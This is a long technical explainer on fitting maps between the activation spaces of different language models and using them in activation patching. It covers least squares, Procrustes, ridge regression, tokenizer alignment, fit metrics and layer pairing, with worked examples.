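# Learned maps between the activations of different models, and their use in patching

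## Activations, hookpoints and patches

A learned map between activation spaces is a function that converts one neural network's internal activations into activations that a second network can use. To get one, researchers run both networks on the same text, record the vectors that each computes at a chosen place, and fit a function (usually a matrix) from the first set of vectors to the second. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a trained network arrives at its outputs by studying its internals. The motive is mostly practical, because tools built on one language model's internals do not work on the next, and new models come out constantly. It is much less clear how far to trust an experiment that uses such a map, which depends on what activations are and what overwriting one does.

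### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of numbers called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, which works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a final matrix produces the logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

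The layers do not replace the vectors they receive. They add to them. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, write the update as

h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)

where h_l is the state that enters layer l and F_l(h_l) is whatever the layer computes from it. After two layers, then, a token's vector is its embedding plus the output of layer 1 plus the output of layer 2. This running sum is the residual stream.

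Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and what one layer adds stays there for all later layers unless one of them cancels it. They also note that the stream has no privileged basis. Rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So the 300th number in the vector has no meaning by itself, and two models trained separately could hold the same information in quite different coordinates. Researchers who learn maps between models hope that this is the case, since a matrix can undo a change of coordinates. Copying raw numbers from one such model to another should not work, even when the vectors have the same length.

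An activation is the vector that a model computes at one place in the network for one token. In GPT-2 small, an old 12-layer model that researchers still use widely, a residual-stream activation has 768 numbers. A hookpoint is a named place where a researcher can access an activation. The term comes from TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying the internals of language models. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* explains that a hookpoint normally passes its input through unchanged, but a researcher can attach a function to it that records the vector, edits it or replaces it with another. For example, `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` is the hookpoint for the residual stream after block 5. Other hookpoints are inside individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer.

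### Features, probes, dictionaries and steering vectors

Much interpretability work assumes that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. On this view, an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions plus a constant, and most of the weights are zero for any given input. Bello and colleagues build on this assumption. It remains a hypothesis, but it has been productive, and the field's main tools depend on it.

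The simplest tool is the linear probe. A researcher collects activations with labels, such as whether the sentence was true, and fits a direction w and a constant b so that the sign of w·h + b predicts the label. A successful probe shows that a linear function can extract the information from the activations, but not that the model uses it. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, 2026) likewise argues that being able to decode something from a whole activation vector is weaker evidence than being able to use the vector inside a model.

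A sparse autoencoder (SAE) goes after many features at once. It is a trained dictionary with far more entries than the activation has dimensions. Given an activation h, the encoder computes a non-negative strength a_f for each entry, and sets all but a few to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum,

ĥ = Σ a_f d_f + b

where each d_f is a feature direction. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, worked with dictionaries of tens of thousands of entries or more, of which only hundreds are active at a time. The reconstruction is never perfect, and no edit to the features can touch the leftover h − ĥ. The leftover can matter. In Gemma 3 4B, a Google model, Qian and Scherrer could switch the output to English by adding a single direction to the residual stream, yet no set of sparse features reproduced the effect.

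Steering vectors are directions that people add to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, compute one from as little as a pair of prompts. For example, they run the model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtract the second activation from the first at a chosen layer, multiply the difference by a strength coefficient, and add the result to the stream while the model processes other text. Adding a "weddings" vector at the best layer of GPT-2 XL raised the share of completions about weddings from about 2% to over 90%.

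### Patching within one model

Activation patching is more like a controlled experiment. One takes an activation from a run on one prompt, writes it into a run on another, and sees how the output moves. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* has a small worked case in GPT-2 small. The clean prompt opens with "After John and Mary went to the store" and continues "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", so the right next word is John. The corrupted prompt is identical except that John does the giving, which makes Mary the right answer. The procedure is then:

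1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and note the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but at one hookpoint and one token overwrite the activation with the saved clean one. The later layers carry on from there.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards the clean answer.

The measure is the logit difference, here the logit for John minus the logit for Mary. It is 4.276 on the clean prompt, which means that the model gives John about 72 times the probability of Mary (e to the power 4.276). On the corrupted prompt it is −2.738, about 15 to 1 the other way. To make patches comparable, one rescales:

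recovered fraction = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

The notebook shows its patched results only as a plot, so the figure in the last row below is invented to show the arithmetic: 3.575 + 2.738 = 6.313, and 6.313 / 7.014 ≈ 0.90.

| Run | Who gives the milk | Logit difference | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Mary | 4.276 | 1 |
| Corrupted | John | −2.738 | 0 |
| Patched (illustrative) | John, with one clean activation written in | 3.575 | 0.90 |

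Repeating the patched run for every layer and token position shows where the model holds the information that determines its answer. In the early layers, only the second mention of the name matters, because it is the only token that differs between the prompts. Heads in layers 7 and 8 then move the information to the final token. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* repeats the experiment on eight prompts, where patching the residual stream at the right position also restores nearly all of the clean performance.

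The logit difference can be a better metric than the probability of the right answer. Like the probability, it doesn't change when a constant is added to every logit. It also cancels much of what the two prompts have in common, such as the model's tendency to predict a name at this position. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that probability can miss components that work against the correct answer.

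The direction of copying also matters. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish denoising from noising. Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether they are enough to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether the behaviour depends on the clean ones. Suppose a component fires only when both A and B are correct. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run has no effect because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone in the clean run stops the component from firing. Someone who tried only denoising A would wrongly conclude that it was irrelevant.

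Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key tokens instead of swapping in another word. Zhang and Nanda found that in GPT-2 XL the noise made the peak patching effect in factual recall two to five times as high as word swaps did, and in GPT-2 small it gave one helpful attention head the wrong sign. They suspect that the noise pushes the model off distribution, into states that ordinary text does not produce, where its usual mechanisms break down. An activation translated by a learned map could easily push the model off distribution too.

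### Why people want maps between models

So far, the copied activation has come from the model that receives it. Learned maps are more interesting when the source and receiver are different model versions. A version may be a checkpoint saved partway through training, a fine-tune trained further for a particular purpose, a model of another size from the same family, or a successor that replaces the model.

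*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) describes the practical need for maps between models' activations. Its examples of tools include a probe that detects when a model is about to answer incorrectly and a steering vector that suppresses refusals. Each depends on one model's activations, so neither applies directly to a successor or a competing model. The same is true of SAE dictionaries. Activation vectors also often differ in length between models. For example, a steering vector of 768 numbers cannot be added to Gemma 3 4B's residual stream, which has 2,560. Without a map, somebody has to collect data and rebuild the tools for each release.

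A map can save that work only if the two models have enough in common, and good behaviour in both doesn't guarantee that they do. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined GPT-2 models that all score at least 98.9% on the John-and-Mary task in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. They replaced the activations of small sets of attention heads with those from a run on another prompt, and measured how often the answer changed to match that prompt. At a threshold of 95%, some models needed two heads and others needed three, even though they differed only in their training seed.

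Papers often call a learned map a "projection". In strict mathematical usage, a projection is a linear map that gives the same result whether it is applied once or twice. A map from 768 dimensions to 2,560 cannot be a projection in this sense, because it cannot be applied to its own output. Bello and colleagues say in a footnote that they use the word loosely, for a general linear transformation to a subspace. Sudakov and colleagues also call the learned matrix between two models' activation spaces a projection.

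### Four uses of a vector from elsewhere

The output of a learned map can be used in several ways, some of which need a much better map than others.

Reading the translated vector with a probe requires the least accuracy from the map. The receiver does not run on the vector. If the map makes an error e, the score of a probe with direction w changes by w·e, so an error at right angles to w has no effect on it.

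Adding a direction to the receiver's own activation is a more demanding use of a map, because later layers have to respond to the direction. But the native activation (the one the receiver computed itself) stays in place, and a small strength coefficient limits the damage from a bad direction. A large enough coefficient can still ruin the output, so this ranking of uses by how demanding they are is a rule of thumb.

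Replacing one activation removes that protection. Overwriting h with v is the same as adding v − h at full strength, which brings in all of the map's error along with whatever the experimenter wanted to transfer. It also erases everything the receiver had stored at that token and layer, including information unrelated to the experiment. Attention reduces the damage, since later layers can still draw on native activations at the other tokens. Zhang and Xin call replacement a much stronger intervention than additive steering for similar reasons.

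Replacing the whole stream at a layer, for every token, means that the later layers receive nothing computed by their own model's earlier layers. The result is a stitched model, in which the lower layers of one network feed the upper layers of another. The vectors must also line up token by token, which is one reason Zhang and Xin chose two Pythia models that share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens.

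Success at one of these uses is therefore poor evidence of success at the more demanding ones. For example, a map can transfer a probe well but be useless for replacing activations.

### What a patch primitive would have to do

Some uses of patching treat the patch as a basic operation to build on. We call such a patch a "patch primitive", though the phrase has no settled use in the literature. As a working definition, a patch primitive is an intervention step whose effect can be read as a fact about the receiver without checking each time. This definition leads to three requirements.

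Writing a native activation back where it came from must change nothing. Otherwise, the patching procedure has effects of its own that can't be separated from those of the vector. Zhang and Xin ran this check on Pythia-410M, their receiver. Its output contained the right answer to 8.84% of 396 questions both without intervention and with its own activations written back through the hook. The hook therefore did not change accuracy, but this check does not test the map. Translated activations did far worse as replacements in the same experiment.

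The effect must also depend on what the vector contains. Qian and Scherrer show that a patch can raise a translation score without transferring the sentence's meaning. They took sentences that Gemma 3 4B translates well in one language direction and badly in another, and copied the last token's activation from the successful run into the failing one. Where the successful run was translating into English, a patch at layer 16 raised the score against the English reference by 28.5 points on chrF++, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. An activation from a different sentence also raised it by 28.5 points, and the average over all sentences raised it by 31.8, because the patch was switching the output language. The vector's content mattered at layer 17 on multiple-choice reading questions with four options. The matching activation brought accuracy to 71%, while activations from other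 questions and the average activation gave about 25%, which is chance.

A donor from the wrong prompt is therefore an almost obligatory control. Another control is a random vector of the native length, which reduced the score to zero in Zhang and Xin's receiver. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) uses a graded version of this control, replacing each successful patch with a vector of equal length at a chosen angle to the original, up to a random direction.

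Finally, the result must hold on prompts other than those used to establish it. Otherwise each new prompt needs its own check, and the definition fails. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results, even within one model, never show how the model behaves on untested prompts. A learned map adds a second risk, because it was also fitted on a particular set of prompts and may be wrong on others.

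He et al. give a partial answer to how many tests are enough to support a claim about a mechanism. Let α be the tolerated error rate, and let D be the average information that each intervention gives against the nearest mechanism that would make the claim false. Certifying the claim then takes at least log(1/α)/D interventions on average, which is about 300 for a 5% error rate and D = 0.01. If the available interventions cannot distinguish the two mechanisms, D is zero and no number of interventions is enough. In language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, they certified 220 of the 223 claims they audited, so the required number of interventions is often practical. But each certificate covers one stated claim under one experimental design, and a patch primitive would have to be reliable well beyond that.

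## How a map between activation spaces is fitted

Fitting a map means choosing a family of functions and searching it for the member with the smallest error on paired source and receiver activations. The usual family is the affine maps,

T(h) = W h + b

where h is a source activation, W is a matrix, and b, the bias, is a fixed vector. One W and one b serve every token. If source activations have d_A numbers and receiver activations have d_B, then W has d_B rows and d_A columns. Between widths of 2,304 and 3,584 that comes to about 8.3 million weights, so the map needs a fair amount of text.

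The procedure is:

1. Run both models on the same text and record the activations at one hookpoint in each. (Which two hookpoints to pair is a separate choice.)
2. Pair the activations token by token, and set some of the text aside for testing.
3. Centre the activations: subtract from each model's activations their mean over the fitting text, μ_A for the source and μ_B for the receiver.
4. Fit W on the centred pairs.
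5. Translate the source activations from the held-out text and compare them with the receiver's own.

Centring determines the bias, because the full map is T(h) = W(h − μ_A) + μ_B, which gives b = μ_B − W μ_A. The means μ_A and μ_B should be computed from the fitting text alone, or information about the test set leaks into the map. *From Associations to Activations* (2026), which compares word vectors taken from language models, computes the means on the training words and applies them to the test words.

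### When the tokenizers differ

Step 2 is trivial if both models split text into tokens the same way, but it can fail if they don't. *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains one feature dictionary for several language models, gives an example in which one model treats "1989" as a single token and another splits it into "198" and "9". The activation at "198" can't be paired because the first model has no activation computed from the text up to exactly that point. Pairing tokens by their position in the sequence would also misalign every later pair.

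*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) matches windows of text instead. Its algorithm moves through both token sequences and closes a window when the tokens in it decode to the same string for both models. It keeps only the activation at the last token of each window, where both models have read the same text. *SharedSAE* extends this to four tokenizers at once and skips special tokens and pure whitespace.

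*Cache-to-Cache* (2025) passes stored attention data from a source model to a receiver model. To match tokens, it decodes each receiver token into text and re-encodes that text with the source's tokenizer. If this produces several source tokens, it keeps either the first or the longest. According to *Swarm Telepathy* (2026), such matching drops tokens and may lose important information. Its method keeps both token sequences whole and aligns them by character position, but this requires an attention mechanism between the two models, which a simple matrix does not provide.

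Another way to avoid the problem is to use less of the text. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, use only words that are a single token in all five of their model families, which leaves 13,369 of the 40,000 most frequent English words. *Dead Weights, Live Signals* (2026) pairs only the final token of each prompt. Such a map is fitted to a narrow sample of activations and may not work in the middle of a sentence.

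### Least squares

Let X be the matrix whose columns are the centred source activations, one column per token, and let Y hold the receiver's in the same order. Least squares picks the W that minimises ‖WX − Y‖², the squared error summed over all tokens and coordinates. Setting the derivative to zero gives

W = Y X^T (X X^T)^(-1)

The first part, Y X^T, is the cross-covariance up to a constant factor. It measures how each receiver coordinate varies with each source coordinate. The inverse corrects for correlations among the source coordinates.

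That inverse exists only if the source activations vary in every direction, which they cannot do if there are fewer tokens than dimensions. When the inverse doesn't exist, infinitely many matrices fit equally well, because adding any Δ with ΔX = 0 leaves the output on the fitting data unchanged, though it can change the output on new text a great deal. The standard remedy is to use the pseudoinverse X⁺. Of the matrices that fit equally well, W = Y X⁺ has the smallest sum of squared entries.

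The pseudoinverse is still sensitive to noise in directions where the source varies only slightly. The singular value decomposition factors X into a rotation, a stretch along each axis by a singular value s, and another rotation. The pseudoinverse replaces each nonzero s with 1/s, so it multiplies the component along a direction with s = 0.01 by 100, including any noise in it.

Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared entries of W, and has the solution

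W = Y X^T (X X^T + λI)^(-1)

This replaces 1/s with s/(s² + λ). With λ = 0.01, the factor for s = 0.01 falls from 100 to about 1, while the factor for s = 10 stays at about 0.1. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) sets λ to 1% of the average squared singular value. Murphy and Brostow try a range of values and keep the one that works best on words left out of the fit.

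The choice of fitting method can matter a lot when data is scarce. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) used activations to transfer a fine-tuning update from one image model to a wider one. Without the update, the wider model averaged 58.76% on eight classification tasks. With the update, using 32 images for fitting, it averaged 42.38% with a pseudoinverse solution, 57.68% with a ridge penalty, and 64.59% with maps restricted to rotations. The experiment transferred weight changes rather than activations, but a nearly singular activation matrix causes the failure in both cases.

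### Orthogonal Procrustes

The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to minimise the same error over a much smaller family:

minimise ‖RX − Y‖² subject to R^T R = I

An orthogonal map can only rotate or reflect the activations. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists what each family of maps preserves. Orthogonal maps preserve all distances and angles between activations, while uniform scaling preserves only the angles. Adding a constant vector preserves the distances but not the angles, and general affine maps preserve neither.

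The solution takes three lines. Expanding the squared error gives

‖RX − Y‖² = ‖RX‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(R^T Y X^T)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. R does not change lengths, so ‖RX‖² = ‖X‖², and only the last term depends on R. Now take the singular value decomposition of the cross-covariance, Y X^T = U Σ V^T. The trace becomes tr(ZΣ) with Z = V^T R^T U, which is itself orthogonal. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the trace is largest when Z is the identity, and that gives

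R = U V^T

Procrustes keeps the pairs of directions found in the cross-covariance and discards how strongly each pair covaries. Murphy and Brostow point out that as λ grows, the ridge regression solution approaches Y X^T/λ, and the rotation contained in that matrix is the Procrustes solution. The computation also needs little memory because, as Rinaldi and colleagues explain, one can add up the products and the means batch by batch and discard the activations.

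If the receiver is wider than the source, R is a tall matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1. R^T R = I still holds, so the map places the source's space inside the larger one without distortion. If the receiver is narrower, no matrix can satisfy R^T R = I, because some source directions must map to zero. People usually compute U V^T anyway, which gives R R^T = I instead, so the map discards some directions and rotates the rest. ‖RX‖² now depends on R, so U V^T still maximises the trace but need not minimise the distance.

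Scarce data also leaves part of the rotation undetermined. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) rotates a model's activations for claims in other languages towards those for English. It uses 750 claims in a space of at least 3,072 dimensions, so the data determines the rotation on fewer than a quarter of the directions. But the remaining directions carried at most 1.7% of a held-out activation, and choosing a different solution there hardly changed the results.

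### A worked example, and what to do with the bias

Suppose that the true relation between two models with two-dimensional activations is

receiver = 2R(source) + (5, 0)

where R is a quarter turn anticlockwise, so that R(x, y) = (−y, x). Four tokens give these pairs:

| Source | Receiver | Receiver, centred |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (5, 2) | (0, 2) |
| (0, 1) | (3, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | (5, −2) | (0, −2) |
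| (0, −1) | (7, 0) | (2, 0) |

The source mean is (0, 0) and the receiver mean is (5, 0). X X^T is 2I and Y X^T is 4R, so least squares returns W = 4R/2 = 2R with bias (5, 0), which is exactly right. Procrustes drops the singular values of Y X^T, which are both 4, and returns R. The missing factor of 2 can be recovered by fitting a single scale factor afterwards, equal to the sum of the singular values divided by ‖X‖², here 8/4. Ridge regression with λ = 2 gives W = 4R/(2 + 2) = R, so the penalty halves the fitted matrix.

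A direction in the source such as (1, 0), which could be a steering vector, should map to 2R(1, 0) = (0, 2). The complete map also adds the bias, giving (0, 2) + (5, 0) = (5, 2) instead. The cosine of the angle between these two results is 4/(2 × √29) ≈ 0.37, so they are about 68 degrees apart. With a larger bias, the result would point almost entirely along the bias, whatever the input direction.

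The reason to leave the bias out is that a direction stands for a difference between activations. For any two source activations,

T(h₁) − T(h₂) = (W h₁ + b) − (W h₂ + b) = W(h₁ − h₂)

For example, (3, 1) and (2, 1) differ by (1, 0). The map sends them to (3, 6) and (3, 4), which differ by (0, 2). Subtracting cancels b, so W alone sends (1, 0) to (0, 2). People often make steering vectors by subtracting one average activation from another, and b cancels there too. So mapping a whole activation requires W and b, but mapping a steering vector or an SAE feature direction requires only W.

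### When a rotation is enough

A rotation leaves every dot product unchanged. If two models disagree strongly about the dot products between tokens, no rotation can line them up. Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, proved a converse: if the dot products approximately agree, then a good orthogonal alignment exists, and Procrustes finds it. Let x_i and y_i be the two models' vectors for item i, both of dimension D, and suppose that

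average of (x_i·x_j − y_i·y_j)² ≤ δ²

over all pairs of items. Then after the best orthogonal alignment Q,

average of ‖Q x_i − y_i‖² ≤ √(2D) δ

In a space of 768 dimensions, √(2D) is about 39, so if the vectors have length 1 and their dot products typically differ by 0.01, the average squared distance is at most 0.39. This corresponds to an average cosine of at least 0.80. The bound weakens as the width grows. At 2,304 dimensions and a typical difference of 0.03, it exceeds 2, the squared distance between unit vectors at right angles, so it guarantees nothing. Maystre and colleagues also construct a case that reaches the bound exactly, so no tighter bound holds in general, but real activations may align much better than this worst case. The theorem covers only the items in the fit. It also comes from work on embedding models, which turn a whole text, image or user into one vector, and not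 from work on residual streams.

Another argument for fitting rotations between language models comes from how they normalize activations. Later matrices can undo a rotation of the residual stream, but Murphy and Brostow prove that they cannot undo uneven stretching, because the model divides each activation by its length before using it. The angles between activations are therefore a property of the model rather than of an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Murphy and Brostow acknowledge that this does not show that two separately trained models have the same angles.

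Their measurements suggest that the angles are similar but not equal. For 56 pairings of language models from different families, they took vectors that push the source model towards a given word, mapped them, and added them to the receiver. They then correlated the side effects on other words with the side effects of the receiver's own vector for the same word. For words not used to fit the map, the correlation about halfway through the network was 0.78 with a rotation and 0.85 with ridge regression. Most of the gap came from unequal scales, since rescaling each model's axes by its own variance before and after rotating raised the rotation's correlation to 0.84.

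### Other things to minimise

Least squares and Procrustes both do direct matching: they try to put translated activations close to the receiver's own. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compare this with task-loss matching. Write f(x) for the source activation on input x, g(x) for the receiver's, and r for the receiver's remaining layers. The two objectives are then

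direct matching: minimise the average of ‖T(f(x)) − g(x)‖

task-loss matching: minimise the average of L(r(T(f(x))), y)

where y is the correct answer and L is the loss on the task, such as the error in classifying an image. Both models stay frozen, and only the map changes. Direct matching has a closed-form solution, and Balogh and Jelasity compute it from just 100 images. Task-loss matching has none, so they start from the direct solution and train the map by gradient descent for 30 passes through the data. Nothing in the task loss keeps translated activations close to native ones, and in practice it often produces off-distribution activations that still get the answer right.

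Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, distinguish two kinds of task-loss matching, one that uses the correct label as the target and one that uses the receiver's own output probabilities. They find that the two can behave differently, but they consider both too permissive. They consider direct matching too strict, because it penalises errors in directions that the receiver's later layers ignore. They instead match the receiver's later activations. They run the receiver on the translated activation, compare the result with its normal activations at every layer from the hookpoint to the one before the output, divide each distance by the size of the normal activation, and average. Errors that grow through the layers therefore add much more to the loss than errors that disappear after one layer. They tested this on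 small image classifiers, so it is still unclear how useful it is for language models.

Any of these objectives can also be used to train maps in both directions. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) train the two maps together, so that one roughly undoes the other.

### What a non-linear map adds

A small neural network, typically a multilayer perceptron, can replace W and represent nonlinear relations that a matrix cannot. There is little evidence that this helps. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared Procrustes, affine ridge regression and a multilayer perceptron on models trained separately in different languages, across 36 language pairs. The perceptron and the affine map gave very similar results.

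The extra flexibility also has drawbacks. A non-linear map T has no single matrix to apply to a direction. T(h₁) − T(h₂) depends on where h₁ and h₂ are, not only on their difference, so a steering vector would translate differently depending on the activation it is added to. A flexible map can also do some of the models' computation itself, which is why researchers who stitch models together have settled on affine maps. Balogh and Jelasity describe these as expressive enough without adding much complexity to the combined network.

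### Two losses that no amount of data removes

A least-squares map returns activations that vary less than the receiver's own. Let E = Y − WX be the errors on the fitting data. At the solution, the errors have no correlation with any source coordinate, since otherwise a change to W would reduce them further. They therefore have no correlation with the output WX, and the two parts add up:

‖Y‖² = ‖WX‖² + ‖E‖²

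The standard measure of fit, R², is 1 − ‖E‖²/‖Y‖². (It has nothing to do with the rotation R.) Substituting gives

R² = ‖WX‖²/‖Y‖²

The map's output has only a fraction R² of the receiver's variance, because the map replaces whatever it cannot predict with the average. If R² is 0.5, translated activations lie on average about 0.71 times (the square root of 0.5) as far from the mean as native ones. Ridge regression shrinks the output further. In the worked example with λ = 2, R² was 0.75 but the output had only a quarter of the receiver's variance.

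Multiplying the map's output by a constant restores the total variance but makes the fit worse. If R² is 0.5, the constant needed is 1.41, and R² falls to about 0.41. A pure rotation keeps the source's variance, so it causes no shrinkage, but adding a scale factor fitted by least squares brings the shrinkage back.

The other loss comes from the difference in widths. A matrix W from 2,304 dimensions to 3,584 has rank at most 2,304, so its outputs span at most 2,304 dimensions. That leaves at least 3,584 − 2,304 = 1,280 perpendicular directions u for which u·(W h) = 0 for every source activation h. In each of these directions, the translated activation always has the value u·b, the receiver's average, while the receiver's own activations can vary. How much this matters depends on how much they vary and whether later layers use those directions. A smooth non-linear map could curve its outputs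 through all 3,584 dimensions, but they would still form a surface of at most 2,304 dimensions. A matrix from 3,584 dimensions to 2,304 can fill the receiver's space, but it discards at least 1,280 source directions.

### Measuring the fit

With fewer tokens than source dimensions, least squares can usually fit any target perfectly, even if the pairs are shuffled, so R² on the fitting data is almost worthless. Measuring R² on held-out text and comparing it with a shuffled control addresses this problem. *Dead Weights, Live Signals* fitted a ridge map from Llama-3.2-1B to Qwen2.5-1.5B on 50 short factual questions and reports an R² of 0.299. With the pairs shuffled, R² was −0.243, which is worse than always predicting the mean. The map therefore captured a real relationship between the two models' activations, though it left about 70% of the variance unexplained.

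Another test is retrieval, which measures how often the native activation closest to a translated one is its true partner. The ranking of methods can depend on the test. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, the affine map had a lower squared error than Procrustes for all 36 language pairs, but Procrustes had better retrieval for all 36, by 11 percentage points on average. Shrinkage may be part of the reason, since it pulls translated activations towards the mean and so towards each other.

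Cosine similarity is a popular but poor measure. Suppose that every receiver activation is the sum of a common vector of length 10 and an individual part of length 1 orthogonal to it. A map that always outputs the common vector has a cosine of 10/√101 ≈ 0.995 with every native activation, but an R² of zero. A map that adds a wrong individual part, also of length 1 and orthogonal to both the common vector and the right part, still has a cosine of 100/101 ≈ 0.99. Subtracting the receiver's mean before taking the cosine makes both failures visible. The first map's output becomes the zero vector, and the second map's cosine drops to 0.

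Centring does not help if one coordinate has a huge variance instead of a large mean. A map that gets that coordinate right and everything else wrong will score well on both cosine and overall R². In the late-layer activations of 7 of 17 language models, Murphy and Brostow found coordinates that had more than ten times the median variance and dominated one of the main directions of variation. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before scoring prevents such coordinates from dominating the score.

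Even a careful measure of distance may not predict how the receiver behaves when it runs on a translated activation. Armstrong and colleagues (2026), cited in *Dead Weights, Live Signals*, found almost no correlation (about −0.07) between a map's R² and how often interventions using the map corrected the receiver's behaviour.

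## Which hookpoint is paired with which

Every fitting method needs paired activations, so the experimenter has to choose where in each model to record them. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers and Qwen2.5 3B has 36, and it isn't obvious which Qwen layer performs the same function as Llama's eighth. Even two models with the same number of layers may compute the same intermediate result at different depths. A map can therefore be poor because the models differ, or only because the experimenter paired the wrong layers.

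### Maps between layers of one model

Depth is easiest to study inside a single model, where the tokenizer, the width and the training all match. This line of work began with the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The logit lens takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer, skips the remaining layers, and applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix W_U directly:

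logit lens(h_l) = LayerNorm(h_l) W_U

The logit lens gives a prediction of the next token before the model has finished its computation. It works reasonably well on GPT-2 and badly on several other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) reports that on BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction was often the token the model had last read, in more than half of the layers. On GPT-Neo 2.7B, the logit lens also systematically favoured some tokens. At most layers, its average predictions diverged from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B diverge by 0.0068 bits, although the second is 75 times the size of the first.

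Their remedy, the tuned lens, puts an affine map in front of the final step:

tuned lens(h_l) = LayerNorm(A_l h_l + b_l) W_U

Each layer has its own A_l and b_l, trained to make the lens's probabilities match the model's final ones. This is task-loss matching with the model's own output as the target. The tuned lens predicted text much better than the logit lens in every model tested.

The improvement suggests that the stream's coordinates change with depth, which Belrose and colleagues call representational drift. They found that the covariance matrices of activations at different layers grew less alike as the layers got further apart. In Pythia 12B, a translator fitted for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with a modest loss, and the loss was larger where the covariances were less similar (a rank correlation of −0.78 between similarity and loss). Choosing a layer one or two away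 from the best one should therefore do little harm, at least within one model. The loss also depends on the direction of transfer. Two coordinates with very high variance appear early in Pythia 12B, and translators trained on layers that have them did worse on layers without them than the other way round.

*Jump to Conclusions* (2023) uses direct matching instead. For any layer and any later layer, it records the activations of both at one random token per text and fits a matrix between them by least squares. In a follow-up, *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024), the map has a bottleneck of 1% of the model's width, or about 41 dimensions in a model of width 4,096.

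Both kinds of map are linear or affine, while the layers they skip are not. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) introduces an alternative to the tuned lens that blocks any further information from earlier tokens after the chosen layer, but runs the model's own remaining multilayer perceptrons. It needs far fewer learned parameters than the tuned lens and has a much lower loss. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, its loss falls below 0.01 around layer 35, while the tuned lens's loss does not fall below 0.01 even at the last layer. So layers differ by computation as well as by a change of coordinates, and an affine map can only undo the change of coordinates. The same problem should arise between models if the source layer is too early, because the map then has to make up for computation that the source model has not yet done.

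### Fixed rules for pairing two models

The commonest rule is equal relative depth, which pairs a layer halfway through one model with a layer halfway through the other. If the source has L_A layers and the receiver has L_B, receiver layer l gets source layer

⌊(L_A / L_B) × l⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. Command-V, a method for moving fine-tuned behaviour between models, uses this rule. Another rule counts back from the output, so that last layer goes with last layer and second-last with second-last, as in *Cache-to-Cache*. For a source with 36 layers and a receiver with 28, the rules give:

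| Receiver layer | Source layer, equal relative depth | Source layer, counting back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 7 | 9 | 15 |
| 14 | 18 | 22 |
| 21 | 27 | 29 |
| 28 | 36 | 36 |

The rules give the same pairing at the output, but their pairings differ by eight layers at the input. Counting back from the output also fails when the source model is shallower, because the receiver's first layers have no source layer to pair with.

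Even "the last layer" can be ambiguous. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the last unit at full depth depends on the model, and that the values it uses at that depth differ by a normalisation step from the hidden state used in its other comparisons. Anyone pairing the last layers of two models should check that both hookpoints are on the same side of the final normalisation.

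*Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) measured how well layers at equal relative depth match, without fitting a map. For each of five models, it computed the distances between the activations for 160 prose texts and correlated these distances across models. The average rank correlation was 0.90 or more at the embedding layer, where shared words make agreement almost automatic. It was lowest a quarter of the way through the network, was between 0.33 and 0.45 in the middle, and recovered to about 0.65 at the final layer. A rotation preserves distances, so it can't improve these correlations, though a general affine map might. Some of the dip could also come from the pairing, if the best partner for a layer at 25% depth is at, say, 35%.

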